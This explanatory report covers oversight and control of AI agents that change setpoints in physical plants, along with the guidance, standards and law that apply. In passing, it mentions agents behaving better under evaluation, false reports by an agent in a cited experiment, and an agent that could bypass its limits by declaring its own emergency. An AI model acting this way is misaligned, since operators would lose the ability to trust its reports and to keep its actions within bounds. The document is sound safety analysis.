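Human approval works when a person has time to understand the command and the command is still valid afterwards. If an agent sends a command every ten seconds and an operator takes 30 seconds to check each one, 40 commands are waiting after ten minutes, and the one under review is almost seven minutes old. Approvals should therefore expire, and the checking program should test each command again just before carrying it out. For a faster process, people can approve a plan or a set of bounds in advance, but the protection then comes mainly from the bounds.

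Approval can also be tied to specific actions. The paper on deposition recipes mentions a system for trapped-ion experiments in which each authorisation token is valid for one operation. In the paper's own project, a person had to authorise any change of coating target or new pair of materials, but this was only a project rule.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for programming PLCs that can give advice, show code or, when an engineer starts the process, compile it. The design aims to prevent generated code from reaching running machinery without somebody knowing. In a demonstration on a sorting machine, the researchers had to explain the physical layout to the model because the list of signals did not convey it. An approver who sees only a signal name and a number lacks the same context, so a request for approval should include the expected effect,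 when it should appear and which earlier changes are still pending.

An emergency override removes the agent's control. It should also cancel queued commands and stop any program the agent has started, or changes may continue after the agent is disconnected. Disconnecting the agent does not undo its earlier changes, so the hospital's boiler could be left with a setpoint of 95 °C. Holding the last setting was harmless in the radio system because the fast controller kept every setting within the power limit, but a plant in the middle of a swing needs a known safe setting to return to.

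Something else must then be able to run the plant. A boiler's PLC can hold a fixed setpoint for days, but staff who have not scheduled hundreds of batteries by hand for two years may be unable to start again within minutes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this skill fades unnoticed while the agent performs well, because the agent's performance figures would not reveal the loss. They propose regular drills that withdraw the agent and test whether the staff on duty can take over in time. For the same reason, they would grant more autonomy based on evidence from rare conditions rather than hours of trouble-free running, and would repeat the assessment whenever the agent's memory or tools change.

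### Emergencies and several agents

Limits on change can delay an urgent correction. With a step limit of 0.5 degrees and a wait of 60 seconds, a 4-degree correction takes eight minutes. Loosening the limits for everyday use would bring back the swing, so it would be better to create separate authority for emergencies. Engineers would list a few actions, such as cutting the burner to minimum, that may bypass the step limit and waiting time. An independent measurement would have to confirm the emergency, because an agent that could declare one itself could get around every limit. Each action would work once and then need a reset, so that it could not become a second, faster control loop.

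The list has to reflect what is safe in that particular process. Reducing heat is safe for a boiler but not for a hospital ward in winter, and in Spain, reductions in solar output helped raise the voltage. Ordinary trips already bypass the controller's limits. No known experiment has given an AI agent its own emergency route and tested whether the agent used it correctly.

Limits on a single agent also fail to restrain a group. Suppose three agents share the process with 60 seconds of dead time, and each corrects half the error every 60 seconds. If their corrections are staggered evenly, the process receives one every 20 seconds and swings more and more widely, even though each agent stays within its limit.

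The limits should therefore apply to the process as a whole, not to each agent separately. In the simplest version, a change by any agent starts a waiting time for all of them. A shared change budget is more flexible. The checking program would convert each proposed change into its expected effect on the shared measurement, such as the temperature at the far end of the hospital, and add up the effects of all changes ordered within one dead time. Once the total reached the budget, it would block further changes by agents. Operators' manual changes would count towards the total, but the program would never block them. The conversion again needs a reasonable model, and an agent that makes frequent changes could use up the budget before another made a more important correction, so part of the budget would need to be kept in reserve.

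Zhang and colleagues propose something close to this, a ledger that links every commitment to one physical quantity and prevents two agents from promising the same quantity. The ledger is meant to stop operators from counting the same reserve power twice, and it would need a time element to prevent swings. Du and Chan find that researchers rarely prove stability for groups of language-model agents. The exceptions with a real safety guarantee are systems such as drone swarms, where a separate filter corrects the routes the model proposes.

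The closest test of a shared limit was on Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's mobile network, where one program vetted both agents' changes. Nobody is known to have tested a shared budget with AI agents on a physical process that has dead time.

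## What official guidance, standards and law require

Plant owners can adopt these safeguards voluntarily. Official documents on AI in plants mostly make recommendations, and most binding rules for plants predate AI agents.

### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

The most specific official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decisions (a "human in the loop"), because of safety and the time AI systems take to respond. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system rewrites control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in when prompted by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change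 in the plant's state. In the hospital example, a second sensor at the boiler outlet would have shown the water getting too hot several minutes before the far sensor did.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data. This advice would keep a language model out of a plant's trip system. It leaves open whether a model should be allowed to change setpoints, even though a setpoint change can create the hazard that the trip system then has to stop.

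The agencies also say that every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the failsafe, and to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features in the products they buy. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems a standing connection into it. A plant that followed this preference strictly could not use an agent that writes setpoints from a vendor's cloud, because the agent would need a route into the plant.

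The agencies' main timing concern is that AI may be too slow for the equipment, and they recommend testing for this before deployment. They do not specify a minimum interval between an AI system's commands. The document also has no legal force, since a disclaimer describes all actions taken under it as voluntary.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

In May, six of the same agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It deals mainly with language-model agents in office computing and refers readers to the December document for OT. It mainly advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that changes pressures at a waterworks.

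The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address speed and repetition as software problems. They warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In one scenario, a small flaw makes several agents plan the same task over and over, handing it back and forth until the computers run short of resources. For excessive resource use, they propose a rate limit that interrupts long-running tasks. Such a limit would not have helped the hospital, where the agent sent only one command every two minutes, which the computers could handle but the pipes could not.

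Some of the other advice needs adapting before a plant could use it. The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the decision to a person, but stopping in the middle of a swing is risky unless the plant also returns to a safe setting. They also suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions with moderate stakes, but agents that read the same late sensor would probably agree on the same wrong correction.

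Two recommendations fit plants well. One is to keep logs that the agent cannot write to and to flag differences between its stated plans and its actions, which could have exposed the false reports in Joo and Kim's experiment. The other is to use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as control failures. For each command a controller can give, analysts ask whether it could cause harm if given too early, too late, in the wrong order or for too long. An analyst who asked this about the hospital agent's setpoint commands would have a good chance of finding the overcorrection before anyone switched the agent on.

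### Functional safety standards

Engineers design safety instrumented systems according to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, the equivalent standard for the process industries. Neither is a law, but regulators commonly treat them as a measure of good practice, so an operator whose plant departs from them may have to justify that after an accident.

IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be independent of the ordinary control system. An agent that writes setpoints is part of the control system, so it should have no access to the safety system's trip logic or limits. The standard also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection by its ordinary control system, so a company could not justify a much weaker trip by arguing that its agent is unusually careful.

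For each safety function, engineers must specify a response time short enough to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. They must also record what they expect to trigger the function and how often, and later compare that estimate with operating experience. If they had assumed one demand a year and an agent caused one a week, they would find the discrepancy, but only after several trips. These requirements cover how quickly the trip acts and how often it is needed, but don't limit how fast the controller issues commands.

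Before modifying a safety system, a plant must analyse the effect on safety, authorise the change and repeat the design steps it affects. Connecting an agent to the ordinary control system should prompt a similar review, because the agent may change how often the safety system has to act. But that review covers only the connection, and the agent can then send thousands of setpoints without further review. If a vendor replaces the agent's language model, the agent's behaviour may change while the plant's own software stays the same, and staff may not realise that the replacement needs review.

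IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its 2010 edition grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, with each level about ten times as reliable as the one below. A table of software techniques lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4 and gives no recommendation for or against it at level 1. This discourages AI inside the safety software, but a designer can still use it if they give reasons. The entry does not apply to an agent in the ordinary control system.

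ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, goes further and sorts AI by its role. AI may carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one indirectly, or be separated well enough to have no effect. An agent that causes a boiler to trip more often would affect a safety function indirectly, even if it had no access to the trip itself. That category describes the hospital agent better than "outside the safety system" does. The report also sorts AI by whether existing safety standards can be applied to it fully, partly with additional methods, or not at all. It contains no requirements. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to provide them, but a technical specification is also voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

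### Which plant controllers the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In essential services, according to the European Commission, these are AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list, so an AI controller in one would be high-risk only by another route, for example as a safety component of a product that needs outside certification.

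Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition in July because lawmakers thought the old wording risked including too many systems. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

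The provider decides what a system's purpose is, so a vendor could describe an agent as an energy optimiser and avoid the first test. The second test limits this. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this test can include systems that at first appear unrelated to safety. The exception for optimisers still leaves a gap because it mentions health and safety but not property. An optimiser that could wreck a turbine without endangering anyone appears to fall outside the definition.

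*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a passage of the EU AI Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". This description covers a fire alarm but not a controller that a waterworks cannot run without, even though the controller's failure may be more dangerous. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a court could still find that such a controller is a safety component because of the harm its failure would cause.

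| AI system | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects overheating and shuts equipment down | Safety component | Its purpose is protection |
| Pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | High-risk | An example in the Commission's draft guidelines |
| Energy optimiser whose failure only wastes energy | Outside | Optimisation, with no danger to people |
| Agent that sets temperatures in a district heating network | Uncertain | Its failure could endanger people, but the network may need it to function |
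| Agent that sets temperatures in a chemical reactor | Outside the infrastructure list | Covered only if product law brings it in |

The first and third rows follow a contrast drawn by the law firm DLA Piper, and the second comes from McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. McCann FitzGerald also lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, so a system that exercises active control can still be high-risk. But the law firm Cuatrecasas reads the same draft as excluding functions in critical infrastructure that only inform or optimise. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle the matter because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the definition changed.

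The text does not specify whether overcorrection through a harmful series of permitted commands is a malfunction. The hospital agent acted as its design led it to, so a vendor might argue that it neither failed nor malfunctioned, but a court would probably look at the result.

### What the Act requires, and from when

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The Act requires stronger oversight for riskier and more autonomous systems, but it does not specify a response time. A working stop button could therefore meet the Act's wording without helping an operator who needs ten minutes to find out what is wrong. The safe state also refers to the AI system, so the plant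 may still be unsafe after the system stops.

The Act requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It calls this a feedback loop, but control engineers use the term differently, and a provider could meet the requirement without considering dead time, the delay before a control change begins to take effect.

Providers will also have to report serious incidents, which could help fill the gap in public records. These include any "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, which providers will have to report within two days. An outage that staff repair the same day might not count as irreversible, so it could go unreported unless it also caused serious harm to people, property or the environment.

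None of these duties applies to a plant controller yet. The July regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in the listed infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private heating company that installed an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the rules. There will probably be disputes over whether replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant change. For now, an operator's main duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of AI.

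Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved machinery to a part of the EU AI Act where most high-risk duties, including human oversight, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, 2026).

### Binding rules in the United States

US rules differ by sector, and those for the electricity grid are the most detailed. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid once the federal energy regulator approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day. The cybersecurity standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A computer running an agent that controls large generators could well meet that test. Its owner would then have to control who can access it and manage changes to its software and security settings,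 though the rules on managing changes don't cover ordinary setpoint changes.

NERC's operating standards deal more directly with speed. Transmission operators must assess their grid at least once every 30 minutes and correct the most dangerous overloads within a set time of no more than 30 minutes. These intervals suit human operators. An agent that acted every ten seconds could make 180 changes between two assessments, although many control rooms assess the grid more often than required. The standards also exclude most equipment on local networks, so they would barely constrain an agent that managed hundreds of small batteries.

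OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforces a process safety rule at plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Each plant must document safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and must review any change to its technology, equipment or procedures other than a like-for-like replacement. Installing an agent would very probably require a review, but the agent's setpoint changes within the documented limits would not, however frequent they were.

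The requirements for water systems are looser. Federal law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review the risks to their equipment, including automated systems, every five years. A utility could introduce an agent and replace its model several times between reviews.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks. The deployer largely decides what the policy contains, so it might or might not include waiting times.

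Contracts can also make voluntary guidance binding. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow, mentioning federal procurement requirements and a NIST initiative on standards for AI agents. It advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks. If an agent damaged a plant, a court or insurer might well ask why the owner had given it a task that six government agencies had advised against.

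### Numerical limits

The two sets of joint guidance and the EU's July regulation give no figure for how fast an agent may change a setting. The nearest figures in official documents apply to equipment, whatever controls it. The Dutch grid operators have proposed a limit on how fast a unit may change its output, which would cover a battery controlled by an AI agent, and NERC has given advice on the periods of turbine reset timers.

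A single minimum wait between commands would not suit all agents. Sixty seconds would be far too short for Joo and Kim's test chamber, which responds over hours, and far too long for a battery that has to steady the grid's frequency. A rule could instead require each plant to document the longest credible dead time of every process an agent can affect, and to use a control outside the agent to enforce a wait longer than that. An inspector could check both numbers without understanding the AI. The same rule could cover emergency routes and shared limits for groups of agents.

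### Whether agents need new rules

One view is that existing safety engineering already covers AI agents, because it never relied on the controller being trustworthy. A trip that cuts the fuel at 90 °C works the same way whether the cause is a stuck valve, a careless operator or a language model. The Simplex arrangement rests on the same principle. The security agencies lean towards this view. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's ACSC write that people are responsible for functional safety when they use AI tools, just as they are with other tools. The Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, so that they can use methods that already work.

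The opposing view rests on how agents differ from other controllers, and much of the evidence for it comes from the May guidance itself. An agent may respond differently to identical prompts and may behave better under evaluation, so a successful acceptance test is weaker evidence than it would be for a PLC. The agencies add that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. In December they had also noted that international AI standards mostly deal with office computing. Zhang and colleagues propose reassessing an agent whenever its memory or tools change, which would go beyond a review only when engineers modify the plant.

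A related dispute concerns who should write the rules. EDRi, a digital rights group, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* to moving machinery out of the AI Act's general framework. It argues that machinery law was not designed for the full range of AI's risks, and that companies may obscure a system's effects by describing it as optimisation or automation. EDRi is mainly concerned with workers' rights, but its point about labels also applies to unstable processes. The argument for sector rules is that their writers know the equipment, whereas a general AI law is unlikely ever to specify details such as a waiting time for a boiler.

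The existing approach is more convincing for a single plant with an independent trip that measures the right quantity. It is weaker when the harm is a loss of service, because the trip itself may cause that loss, and when an agent controls many small devices that no single safety review covers. Even at a well-protected plant, the calculations assume the trip will be needed a certain number of times each year. Engineers can estimate that number for valve failures from decades of records. They have no such records for agents, and a model update could make any they collect out of date.
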